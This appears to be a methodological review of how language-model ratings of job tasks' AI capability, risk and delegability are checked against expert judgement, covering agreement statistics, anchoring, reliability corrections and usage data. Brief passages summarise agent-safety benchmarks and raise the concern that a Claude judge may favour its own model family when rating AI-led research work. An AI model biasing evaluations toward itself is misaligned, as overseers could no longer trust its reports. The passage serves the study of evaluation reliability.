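| Round | Tasks | Labelled as risky | All three agree | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 45% | 61% | 0.464 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 150 | 10% | 84% | 0.585 | 0.861 |
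| 3 | 150 | 25% | 67% | 0.502 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 150 | 13% | 63% | 0.458 | 0.745 |
| 5 | 150 | 20% | 79% | 0.550 | 0.801 |

The team stopped after round 5, when raw agreement was above 75% and AC1 was above 0.8, although round 2 had already met both targets. AC1 rose much more than kappa between the first and last rounds, probably because the coders labelled far fewer tasks as risky. In rounds 3 and 4, the coders also had to use a detailed list of threats, which the team later dropped as too complex. Agreement was higher in round 5, when the coders rated likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, but differences between the samples may explain part of the change.

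Kappa was still only 0.55 after five rounds of discussion among specialists, so a better definition did not remove most of the difficulty. The borderline cases suggest that rating stayed hard because the coders had to imagine both the computer system and the attacker, neither of which is in the task statement. They gave "Negotiate prices or terms of sales or service agreements" a 3, which counts as cyber risk, because the talks might take place online and an attacker could gain from them. Coordinating promotions to keep product catalogues accurate got a 2, which counts as a "no", because criminals would have little to gain from a wrong catalogue. The coders also found that the task alone did not tell them enough, so they began to consult the list of jobs that include it.

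Small models did worse than the coders. Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from round 5 on 84% of tasks, but answering "no" every time would have scored about 80%. Its kappa was 0.44, and it found only 43% of the risky tasks. Another system started with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and sent doubtful tasks, along with related job titles, to a larger model. It found 67% of the risky tasks, but the coders considered half of the tasks it flagged to be safe.

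Agreement on capability can also be low. In the 2023 exposure study, kappa between people and GPT-4 was about 0.2 on whether a chat model alone could halve the time a task takes.

### The risk of what agents do

Raters have more information when they judge something an AI agent has done. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses a panel of five models to judge whether agents act safely when a task involves a risk. Three people independently labelled 84 of the actions as safe or unsafe. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.759, well above the kappa of Bolger and colleagues' coders. The panel's most common label matched the human label in 66 of the 84 cases (79%).

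The sample was chosen to include cases where the panel had split, so the 79% may understate how well the models would do on ordinary cases. The study also had labels for whether the agent noticed the risk and how it responded. Across all three kinds of label, the panel matched people 76.5% of the time, and 97.7% of the time when all five models agreed. On this evidence, unanimous labels need much less human checking than split ones.

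Two smaller comparisons gave similar or better results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and doctoral students with safety expertise judged whether agents had created and reused software tools safely. Kappa was 0.72 for one agent and 0.82 for another, but with only 25 cases per agent, changing a single label would noticeably change these figures. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people graded the severity of unsafe reasoning and answers, rather than agents' actions, from 1 to 5. The correlation between models' and people's scores was 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for answers, slightly higher than the correlation between different people's scores (0.74 and 0.78).

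Even when an action is visible, its label can depend on how risk is defined. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, an agent opened a text file in an editor. A model judged this unsafe when the criterion covered only the agent's awareness of the risk, but safe when it also covered the agent's intent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a model to rate risk on a much larger scale. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying records. The study doesn't report how closely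 Claude's scores agree with human labels, so its large sample doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

In the study, Claude scored each action's consequences and separately judged whether the action had a safeguard (80% appeared to), whether a human was involved (73%) and whether the action was irreversible (0.8%). A reader who disagrees with a risk score can at least see whether the reason might be the severity of the harm or the chance to stop it.

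### Harder, or less well defined?

Chawla and colleagues' data include capability and risk ratings from the same six models. For a typical computer occupation, the standard deviation across the models is 0.68 for risk and 0.22 for reward, so the models differ about three times as much on risk. But the occupations' average scores also vary more on risk, with a standard deviation across the 27 occupations of about 0.58, compared with 0.26 for reward. Dividing the models' disagreement by these figures gives 1.2 for risk and 0.9 for reward, a much smaller difference.

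More than half of the variance between models' risk ratings also seems to come from how strict each model is overall. Models that understood the dangers of each job equally well could still differ in strictness, because the rubric's risk levels can be read in more than one way.

The evidence therefore suggests that risk is less well defined than capability in these studies, but not that it is harder to rate in general. People agreed fairly well when they saw an action and chose between "safe" and "unsafe", but less when they had to imagine the workplace, the attacker and the checks from one sentence. Bolger and colleagues' results suggest that a careful definition can't fully replace that missing information. Some risks may also be harder to judge however well researchers define them, especially rare disasters, for which raters have few past cases to go on.

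A fair test would have the same experts and models rate the same tasks for both capability and risk. The instructions would identify the AI system, who checks its work and who might misuse it. Raters would separately estimate how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and how likely someone is to catch it. If the experts still agreed with each other less about risk than about capability, the better explanation would be that risk is harder to rate.

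## How should ratings be checked against expert judgement?

Experts can check a model's ratings in two ways. In a *blind* design, they rate each task without seeing the model's score. In a *shown-score* design, they see the score and say whether they agree. The shown-score design is quicker, and experts may notice something in the model's reasons that they would have missed. But accepting a score is much weaker evidence than giving the same score independently. An expert who would have rated a task's risk 2 may well accept a 3. If this happened with every rating, agreement would be 100% in a shown-score study, even though a blind study would show that the model's ratings were a full point higher than the experts'.

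### Experts who see the score

Chawla and colleagues used a shown-score design to check their ratings of computer occupations. Six reviewers with expertise in the field each assessed the same 90 tasks. For each task, they saw the six models' mean scores for reward and risk, the standard deviations, and a GPT-4o-mini summary of the models' reasons. They marked each reward score and each risk score "agree", "partially agree" or "disagree". Chawla and colleagues report that the reviewers chose "agree" for 97.2% of the reward scores and 92.6% of the risk scores.

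This is good evidence that the scores contain few obvious errors, because somebody would probably have objected if the models had rated loading printer paper as a serious security risk.

The reviewers' 93% agreement is much better evidence that the summaries are sensible than that the scores are accurate. Reviewers gave one answer for both the score and the summary, so someone who found the reasoning sensible could agree without considering whether a 3.2 should have been a 2.5. We also don't know how often they would have agreed with a wrong score. A researcher could find out by raising or lowering some scores by 1.5 points before showing them to reviewers. If reviewers accepted 85% of the altered scores, their 93% agreement with the real ones would be little evidence of accuracy.

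People also tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of anchoring on labelling in an experiment with 410 online workers, who read quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either in a list or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

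Workers adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The models scored significantly higher when judged against these labels, although their answers had not changed. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but they generally made them more confident. Workers failed basic comprehension questions no more often with suggestions than without, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

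Experts judging work they know may resist suggestions better than online workers. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong labels, including some on tweets that were easy for people to classify but contained a word that misled the model. Anchoring on a suggestion is likely to matter more when no answer is obviously wrong, as with many tasks in the middle of a risk scale.

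Earlier labels can bias models too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked whether campaign messages complied with the rules. It was right 76.3% of the time on its own and 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label. A team that uses a second model to check the first should therefore keep the first model's scores out of the second model's prompt.

### Why 540 answers are not 540 observations

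Chawla and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 90.1% to 94.5% for agreement on risk. They calculated it as if the 540 answers, from six reviewers on 90 tasks, were independent. But the six answers about a task depend on the same score and summary. Several reviewers may object to a misleading summary, or all six may accept a persuasive one. If answers about the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated raters implies that the 540 answers would carry as much information as 216 independent ones, and the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide.

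Answers from the same reviewer are also correlated. One reviewer agreed with 84.4% of the risk scores and another with all of them. The standard deviation of the six reviewers' agreement rates is about twice what chance would produce if all six were equally likely to agree. If we treat the six as a sample of the reviewers the team could have recruited, the interval becomes roughly 87% to 98%.

The team chose 30 tasks with a high gap between reward and risk, 30 with a medium gap and 30 with a low gap, rather than sampling at random from the 609. The 92.6% therefore needs reweighting before it can describe the whole set.

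The team also compared its scores with ratings from people who had not seen them. Workbank, a Stanford University database, contains workers' answers about their own tasks and an expert panel's ratings of how far AI could automate each task. For the 144 tasks in both datasets, reward minus risk was lower when workers said that a task required more expertise or involved more uncertainty, as we would expect. It did not correlate with the experts' ratings.

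Chawla and colleagues conclude that their scores capture something distinct from technical feasibility. They may be right, because the scores subtract risk from reward, which could hide a link between reward and feasibility. Correlating the experts' ratings with reward alone would test the capability rating better.

### Experts who rate blind

The Agent Delegability Index compares its model ratings with blind human ratings of 300 tasks. Jiménez Londoño, one of its two authors, led the human raters, who included students and used the same rubric as the models. The group practised on 20 other tasks, worked in a spreadsheet without model output and used no AI tools. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño report that the human rating matched the combined model rating exactly on 71.0% of tasks, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.85.

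The 71.0% agreement is better evidence than the higher agreement in Chawla and colleagues' review, because the blind design counts a disagreement when a person would have accepted an L1 on seeing it but chose L2 independently.

The main weakness is that the group did not record who rated which task, so the analysis had to treat the whole sheet as the work of one rater. Nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other, and the 0.85 is hard to judge without that figure. The models fall well short of a person if two careful people would agree at 0.95, but they do at least as well as another person would if that figure is only 0.75.

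The choice of tasks probably also favoured the models. The sample includes at least 20 tasks from every major occupational group, including labourers and machine operators, and raters easily agree that software can't do physical tasks such as shovelling gravel. These easy cases raise kappa without testing the harder judgements about office work. Reporting kappa for office occupations alone would be a stricter check. An author also knows how the index's rubric is meant to be read, and an outsider might apply it differently. The registered plan to have three people rate 1,500 tasks would have measured human disagreement, but it has been left for a later version.

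In the second check, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated all 1,500 tasks, with up to four web searches allowed for each. Its kappa was 0.87 with the combined model rating and, on the 300 shared tasks, 0.86 with the human rating. This suggests that looking up how people do a task would not have changed most of the ratings.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño acknowledge that the check by Opus is not human validation. Opus comes from the same developer as the two models it checked and used the same rubric and task statements, so it could repeat their mistakes, which would raise kappa. The agreement with the human rating is more informative, but it relies on the same 300 ratings as the first check.

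*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) measures how much human raters disagree, which the delegability check does not, though for a different kind of score. It scores each O*NET task from 0 to 100 according to whether the worker produces something, such as a report, or judges something, such as whether a report is correct. A language model scored all 19,265 tasks. Four people then rated a random sample of 200 without seeing the model's scores, each other's ratings or the job titles.

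The four people disagreed a great deal. Any two of them typically differed by 24 points on the same task, and their individual averages ranged from 55.5 to 74.3. Reliability, measured by the absolute-agreement ICC, was 0.48 for one person and 0.79 for the average of four. The model's scores correlated with the four-person average at 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.86).

Gan also left out each person in turn and compared how well that person and the model predicted the average of the other three.

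| Person left out | That person's correlation with the other three | The model's correlation with the same three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.79 |

In every comparison in Gan's audit, the model predicted the other raters' scores better than the individual rater did. One person's ratings are very noisy, so a model can do this without being especially accurate. Gan therefore treats the human average as a benchmark and not as the truth. The audit is a good example of how to check ratings, but it doesn't cover Gan's separate scores for AI capability, so it doesn't show that models rate capability well.

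### Who counts as an expert?

Two experts could both give careful blind ratings and be wrong for different reasons. A nurse knows that checking a dose includes reading the chart, asking about allergies and noticing that the patient seems confused, but may not know what the latest AI agents can do. An AI engineer knows the systems but may think of checking a dose as a calculation.

Chawla and colleagues' reviewers were better placed than most experts to check the ratings, because experts in computer occupations may know both the work and the AI systems, while far fewer nurses or judges do. The high agreement in that review is therefore little help in judging the scores that the same models gave to 108 healthcare and legal occupations.

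One solution is to ask each group about what it knows, as Workbank does. Workers could list the steps in a task and say what the task statement leaves out and who would notice an error. Technologists could then judge which of those steps a named AI system can do. For risk, the panel also needs people who have dealt with failures, such as a hospital's patient safety officer. Gao and Huang's panel of people from management, law, ethics and human resources partly meets this need.

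### Correcting for unreliable labels

Noise in the experts' ratings limits a model's correlation with them, as it did for O*NET's work styles. To correct for it, suppose that each rating is a stable part plus a random error. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the model's, they leave the covariance between the two sets of ratings unchanged. But they increase the variance of each set, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Therefore

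observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of experts × reliability of model)

and we can rearrange this to get the correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of experts × reliability of model)

If a model's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.50, and reliability is 0.6 for the experts and 0.9 for the model, the corrected correlation is 0.50 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.68.

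Each reliability in the formula should be for the same ratings that the researcher correlated. If the comparison uses the average of four experts, the expert reliability should be the reliability of that average. The model's reliability is how consistent its scores are between runs. If an index uses a single run, its published scores include random variation, so it is fairer to correct only for the unreliability of the experts' ratings. In the example, that gives 0.50 ÷ √0.6 = 0.65.

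Gan corrects only for unreliability in the human ratings, which raises the correlation from 0.806 to 0.806 ÷ √0.788 = 0.91. This may be slightly too high, because differences in how high each person rates overall lower the reliability estimate of 0.788 but don't affect a correlation. The four people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.52 on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.81 for their combined ordering and a corrected correlation of 0.89.

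The corrected figure estimates how well the model would match the average of a very large number of similar experts. That average could still be wrong, and when the model shares the experts' mistakes, the correction makes their agreement look even stronger. The correction also doesn't account for differences in level between the model's ratings and the experts'.

The result also depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the experts' reliability in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.79, and with 0.75 it would be 0.61. In small samples, the corrected correlation can even exceed 1, which means that a reliability estimate is too low, the errors are related, or the observed correlation is high by chance. Researchers should therefore publish the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities alongside the corrected figure.

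### Can a model take an expert's place?

A researcher can't tell from a correlation, even a corrected one, whether a model is good enough to use instead of another expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding this, which needs at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one expert aside.
2. On each task, compare how close the model and that expert come to the remaining experts' ratings.
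3. Calculate the share of tasks on which the model is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

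The margin is included because using a model costs less than paying people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the model is compared with crowd workers, 0.15 with trained annotators and 0.2 with experts.

Suppose that, on 100 tasks, the expert is closer on 30, the model is closer on 20, and they tie on 50. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.80. The gap of 0.10 is within the margin of 0.2, but its standard error is 0.07, so the test is inconclusive. With the same shares on 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.035 and the model passes the test, even though the expert is still closer more often.

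A pass therefore means that the model isn't much worse than a person, given what people cost. That standard may be reasonable for capability ratings, but it is harder to justify for risk ratings, because the margin is widest for experts, who often cost the most in fields where mistakes do the most harm, such as medicine. A team checking risk ratings could choose a much smaller margin before seeing any results.

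When the test measures closeness by the distance between scores, it penalises a model that is consistently too strict, which Gan's correlations do not. But it still rewards models for matching the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, a model that always predicts the experts' average gets a perfect score. If all the experts overlook a danger, a model whose ratings account for it will do worse than one whose ratings don't.

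The study tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. Results also varied within datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but had trouble with shape. Likewise, a pass on capability ratings would not be evidence that a model can rate risk.

The original test needs the same people to rate every item, which is impractical if only accountants can judge accounting tasks. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws three human ratings for each task, replaces one of them with the model's rating and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the tasks. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If alpha among the people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with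 the model included must stay above about 0.56 in at least 95% of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough for the test. They recommend it only if alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, because there was little agreement for it to reduce.

One real dataset, of photographs with known correct labels, allowed the test's verdicts to be compared with accuracy. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompts raises the figure to 95, but gives each model several chances on the same items.

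### When experts legitimately differ

Suppose three developers rate the risk of letting AI change a company's code as 2, and three security officers rate it as 4. The team should find out why the groups differ before averaging their ratings. If the developers assumed that a colleague reviews every change and the security officers assumed that nobody does, the team can rate the task once for each arrangement, as in the backup example. If both groups assumed the same arrangement but disagree about how serious the harm would be, neither is obviously wrong, and the team should publish both ratings.

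A test of whether a model can replace a person may miss this kind of split. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed the larger of two groups often passed, although it did not represent the smaller group. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three ratings per task from each.

If nobody recorded the groups, a stricter version of the test is available. In that version, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin, because a model that always gives the majority view would make a divided panel look more united than it is.

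### A worked protocol

A team that has several models' risk ratings for 10,000 tasks can check them against expert judgement on a sample. It can group the tasks by the models' average score (low, medium or high) and by whether the models agreed, then draw tasks from all six groups. The sample should include enough high-risk tasks because decisions depend on them, and enough disputed tasks because at least one model must be wrong about each. It should also include tasks on which the models agreed, because otherwise the team would miss errors that all the models share.

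The team then has to weight the results. To simplify, suppose the models agree on 8,000 tasks and disagree on 2,000, and the team draws 200 from each group. The experts' average falls in the same risk band as the models' average for 90% of the agreed tasks and 60% of the disputed ones. The unweighted figure is 75%, but disputed tasks make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the full set. The correct estimate is

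0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Its 95% interval is about 3.6 points either way, the same as for a simple random sample of 400. But a random sample would contain only about 80 disputed tasks, which would widen the interval for those tasks from 7 points either way to 11.

The team draws another 100 tasks to try out the instructions and tune the prompt. It does not look at the 400 tasks until the prompt and the choice of models are final.

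Three people who do the job and three who know the AI systems then rate each task blind, and the team records who rated what. Even if one person's reliability were as low as in Gan's audit, the average of six ratings would have a reliability of 0.85. At three minutes per rating, six ratings for each of 500 tasks would take 150 hours of expert time. This costs far more than the models' ratings, but it is feasible for an index that governments may use.

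Once the blind ratings are locked, the experts can see the models' scores and reasons and say whether they would change their own ratings. This keeps the main benefit of the shown-score design without affecting the blind ratings. Some changes will come from good arguments and others from anchoring. Showing a deliberately wrong score for a few tasks helps tell the two apart.

The table shows the 95% intervals that the team could expect from simple random samples of 100 and 400 tasks.

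| Result in the sample | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models and experts choose the same risk band for 80% of tasks | 72% to 88% | 76% to 84% |
| Models correlate with the experts' average at 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Average difference between models and experts, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point | ±0.20 points | ±0.10 points |

Quadrupling the number of tasks makes the intervals about half as wide. A hundred tasks are enough to detect that the models are half a point too lenient on average, but would rarely be enough to choose between two models whose ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.70 and 0.75.

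These intervals also assume that errors on different tasks are independent. If the 400 tasks came from 40 occupations, with ten tasks each, and errors within an occupation correlated at 0.1, they would give as much precision as about 210 independent tasks (400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1)). Gan's 200 tasks largely avoid this problem because they come from 180 occupations. But Gan's raters did not need to know the jobs, whereas a team that wants workers' judgements would have to recruit from every occupation in its sample.

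## Do the ratings match what AI systems and workers do?

Experts who rate tasks blind are making predictions, just as the models are. Checking these predictions requires evidence of what happened, such as which tasks people bring to AI or how well an AI system did on them. Many studies instead compare their index with an earlier one, which is easier but much less informative.

### Agreement with other indices

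Before rating any tasks for the Agent Delegability Index, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a prediction that its occupation scores would have correlations between 0.40 and 0.80 with two existing exposure indices. Correlations below that range would cast doubt on the new index, and correlations above it would mean that the index added little to the existing ones. The correlations were 0.93 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and 0.89 with those of Felten and colleagues. The researchers therefore report that the prediction failed and that the index contributes a distinction between partial and full delegation, a record of barriers and coverage of 146 countries, rather than a new ranking of occupations.

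The 0.93 is also weak evidence that either index is right, since the same O*NET wording could have misled both sets of raters.

Much of the correlation also comes from the distinction between office jobs and other jobs, which nobody disputes. In the delegability index, the four groups of office occupations average between 64% and 82%, while the manual groups average between 12% and 18%. From these averages and the number of occupations in each group, we can estimate that a label that records only whether an occupation is an office job, with no judgement about AI, would correlate with the index at roughly 0.7.

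The office label doesn't explain all of the agreement between the two indices. If it were as strongly related to the 2023 scores as to the other index, the two would still correlate at about 0.85 within office jobs and within other jobs. This remaining agreement is more interesting, but it could still come from similar judgements. To show agreement beyond the office divide, a study should report the correlation within office occupations.

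Indices that use a different method are more independent, but they often measure something else. The delegability index correlates with Webb's patent-based scores, which don't use language model ratings, at 0.11 for AI patents and −0.74 for robot patents. The negative correlation makes sense because robots suit the physical work that software agents can't do. The weak correlation for AI patents could mean that the models' ratings are wrong, but it could equally mean that older AI patents describe technology unlike today's agents.

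### Who uses AI, and for what

Henseke and colleagues tested their index against workers' reports of whether they use AI. The index predicted these reports with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen AI user has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user:

AUC = (pairs in which the user scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs of one user and one non-user

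Suppose three users work in jobs that score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, and two non-users work in jobs that score 0.45 and 0.20. The user's job scores higher in four of the six pairs of a user and a non-user, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and an index that scored every user's job above every non-user's would give 1.

An AUC of 0.72 is clearly better than guessing, though it leaves more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. It also measures only ranking, so halving every score would not change it. Comparing the index with a simple predictor is more useful than comparing it with chance, because even a crude predictor can do fairly well. For example, if 80% of users and 45% of non-users had office jobs, the office label alone would have an AUC of 0.68.

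The delegability index correlates at 0.69 with observed use of Claude across occupations, well below its 0.93 correlation with exposure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño take this as a sign that occupations rank differently on capability than on use. That is plausible, but noise in the usage data would also lower the correlation. The test is also not fully independent, because the ratings came from Anthropic's models and the usage data from its customers. If those models give higher ratings to the kinds of work that people already bring to Claude, the correlation with usage will be inflated.

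Across 101 countries, the correlation between delegability and use rises to 0.86, but income could account for much of this, which makes it weaker evidence about the ratings. Each occupation gets the same score in every country, so countries' index values differ almost entirely because of how many people do each kind of work. Richer countries have more office jobs, and they probably also have more people who can afford AI. The delegability index's correlation with the logarithm of income per head is about 0.84 (the square root of the reported R² of 0.71).

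Chawla and colleagues compared their ratings with the number of Claude conversations that Anthropic's Economic Index assigns to each computer task. The ten most common tasks account for most of these conversations, and eight of the ten belong to the high-reward, medium-risk "sweet spot". The team says this supports its method, but how much it does depends on how common sweet-spot tasks are overall.

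| Type of task | Share of all 609 tasks | Number among the ten most common |
|---|---|---|
| High reward and medium risk | 38% | 8 |
| High reward, any risk | 45% | 9 |
| Medium risk, any reward | 76% | 9 |
| High risk, any reward | 12% | 0 |

Ten tasks picked at random would include eight or more from the sweet spot less than 1% of the time. That is evidence for the reward ratings, although the ten tasks may be closely related because so much use of Claude is coding. The absence of high-risk tasks from the list is very weak evidence for the risk ratings, because ten random tasks would include none about 27% of the time.

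Chawla and colleagues add that high-risk tasks are rare among Claude conversations as a whole. But only one of their 74 high-risk tasks has a high reward, compared with more than half of the medium-risk ones. People may avoid the high-risk tasks because they are dangerous, or because AI saves less time on them. Comparing how often people use Claude for high-risk and medium-risk tasks with the same reward would help distinguish these explanations.

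Ten tasks are a small sample for a test. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks across all occupations in Claude.ai conversations, and the top ten made up 24% of its sample. Testing the ratings on the other tasks would show whether the ratings also predict differences among tasks people bring to Claude less often.

### Why use is a poor answer key

Whether people use AI for a task depends on more than how well AI can do it. A hospital may forbid a tool that works well, and a shop owner may never have heard of it. People also try AI on tasks that it does badly. Raw conversation counts also depend on how many people do a task, so a task done by millions will produce more conversations than one done by a few hundred, even if AI is equally good at both. In its labour market research, Anthropic treats capability and use as separate inputs, using the 2023 exposure scores for what is theoretically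 possible and its Economic Index for what people do.

Workers' use of AI can still reveal some rating errors. If workers use AI for a task every day and keep the results, a capability rating of zero is probably wrong. Low use is harder to interpret because it is compatible with almost any rating.

How much workers use AI for a task doesn't clearly show whether its risk rating is correct. If many accountants use AI to file tax returns, the task may be safe, or they may not have noticed the errors yet. If few do, they may be avoiding a real danger, or their firm may have bought different software. A risk rating of 5 could be correct whether use is high or low.

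A better test of a risk rating would count harmful outcomes and divide by the number of times people used AI:

harm rate = harmful incidents ÷ uses

In an invented example, an insurer records 40 serious errors in 10,000 AI-assisted claims and 5 in 100 AI-assisted legal letters. The claims produced eight times as many serious errors, but the letters had a higher error rate (5% versus 0.4%). To test Chawla and colleagues' risk scores, the insurer would also need the rate of serious errors in the same work done without AI, because those scores measure only the risk that AI adds.

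### A null result and two ways to read it

Chawla and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on AI use. They compared their *gain*, the reward score minus the risk score, with Workbank, the database of answers from 1,361 workers and an expert panel. Gain had no significant correlation with the panel's ratings of how far AI could automate the same 144 tasks.

The team interprets gain as measuring something distinct from technical feasibility. There is a reasonable case for this, since Workbank's experts rated automation, while the reward score is about an expert who works with AI and checks the results. Subtracting risk could also have hidden a link between reward and feasibility.

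We can estimate how much the subtraction matters. Across the 27 occupations, risk has a standard deviation of about 0.58 and reward only 0.26. Suppose that the tasks vary in similar proportion, that reward correlates with the experts' ratings at 0.5, and that risk is unrelated to both. Then

correlation of gain with experts = (0.5 × 0.26) ÷ √(0.26² + 0.58²) = 0.20

A test on 144 tasks would miss a correlation of 0.20 about a third of the time, so a null result for gain is quite possible even if the reward ratings are good.

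The less favourable reading is that the reward ratings don't track what AI can do. The published test doesn't rule this out, because the team reports correlations for gain but not for reward alone. The team also treats the correlations it found as evidence that the scores are reliable, and the missing correlation as evidence that the scores capture something new, so almost any result could have supported the method.

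Correlating reward alone with the experts' ratings would help decide between the interpretations. If the two were unrelated, either the models or the experts would be misjudging feasibility, and finding out which would require testing AI systems on the tasks.

### Letting AI attempt the work

The survey by Mertens and colleagues (2026), which supplied the worker ratings for Lyu and Thompson's audit of model judges, comes closer to such a test. Its grades are for work that an AI system produced, so they can be evidence against a rating in a way that another index cannot.

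The time a worker saves doesn't correspond exactly to a capability rating. A draft that scores 5, below the pass mark of 7, may still halve the time a task takes if the edits are quick, while one that scores 8 may save no time if the worker has to repeat the research to check it.

The survey doesn't yet support many conclusions about single occupations either, because the occupation averages in the audit were so noisy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising their reliability from 0.093 to 0.8 would take about 39 times as many ratings, or about 570 per occupation instead of 15. Reliability may be low partly because the outputs really are about equally usable across occupations. The survey covers written work, which leaves out most of the physical tasks that give an index its wide spread.

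For now, the survey is more useful for comparing kinds of tasks than for ranking occupations. A researcher could pool the tasks into those a panel rated high and those it rated low, then compare how many outputs passed in each group.

Researchers could test the levels of the delegability index directly with agents, since an agent should be able to complete any L3 task on its own. For example, an agent could attempt 100 tasks from each of three levels, and workers could judge the results without seeing the ratings.

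| Level the models gave | Tasks attempted | Completed acceptably with no human step |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100 | 10 |
| L2 | 100 | 35 |
| L3 | 100 | 60 |

The models rank the tasks in the right order overall, since success rises with each level. But agents failed 40 of the tasks rated L3, and they needed no human step on 35 of the tasks rated L2. If the index published the share of tasks rated L3 as the share that agents can complete, it would include some tasks they can't complete and miss some they can, and these errors would only partly cancel.

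A good first test would use the 42 tasks that people rated L3 and the models' combined rating placed at L2. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that the disagreement is almost entirely about whether someone still has to check the agent's result. Running an agent on those tasks several times and counting the errors would provide evidence, though the raters would still have to agree on how many errors are acceptable.

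They also report that full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, since shorter tasks are often brief parts of physical work and longer ones tend to contain a step that needs a human. This finding needs the same kind of test, because the models estimated both the task's length and its level of delegation in the same answer, and nobody has timed the work or seen an agent finish it.

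Chawla and colleagues call on researchers to link occupational tasks to measurements of capability and risk. They mention GDPval, a benchmark of work products from real occupations, as a useful step toward measuring capability. Risk will take longer to measure. If an agent completes 300 attempts without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be far too high for a task where one failure could kill a patient. Testing agents under attack can reveal some failures sooner, but it doesn't show how often attacks will happen in practice.

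### When a developer's model rates its own work

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, differs from the indices above because the rater reads records of how people and AI did a task, rather than a sentence about what AI could do.

The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

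IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail on the procedure:

1. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people did the tasks in each category and how much AI contributed.
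4. A separate Claude model judged the automation level.

Neither account mentions people checking the levels. The separate judge may catch careless mistakes, but it comes from the same family as the model that did much of the work and the model that investigated it. If it favors its own family, it could give Claude too much credit. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

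The 26% headline figure also depends on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. At least 64% of the work is at AL3, so if another rater moved a tenth of that up a level, the figure would rise to about 32%. If the rater moved a quarter of the AL4 work down, it would fall below 20%. Small shifts like these can't explain the rise since February. It would still be worth checking whether staff had begun to write about Claude's part in their work more often, since a judge that relies on written records could count better documentation as more automation.

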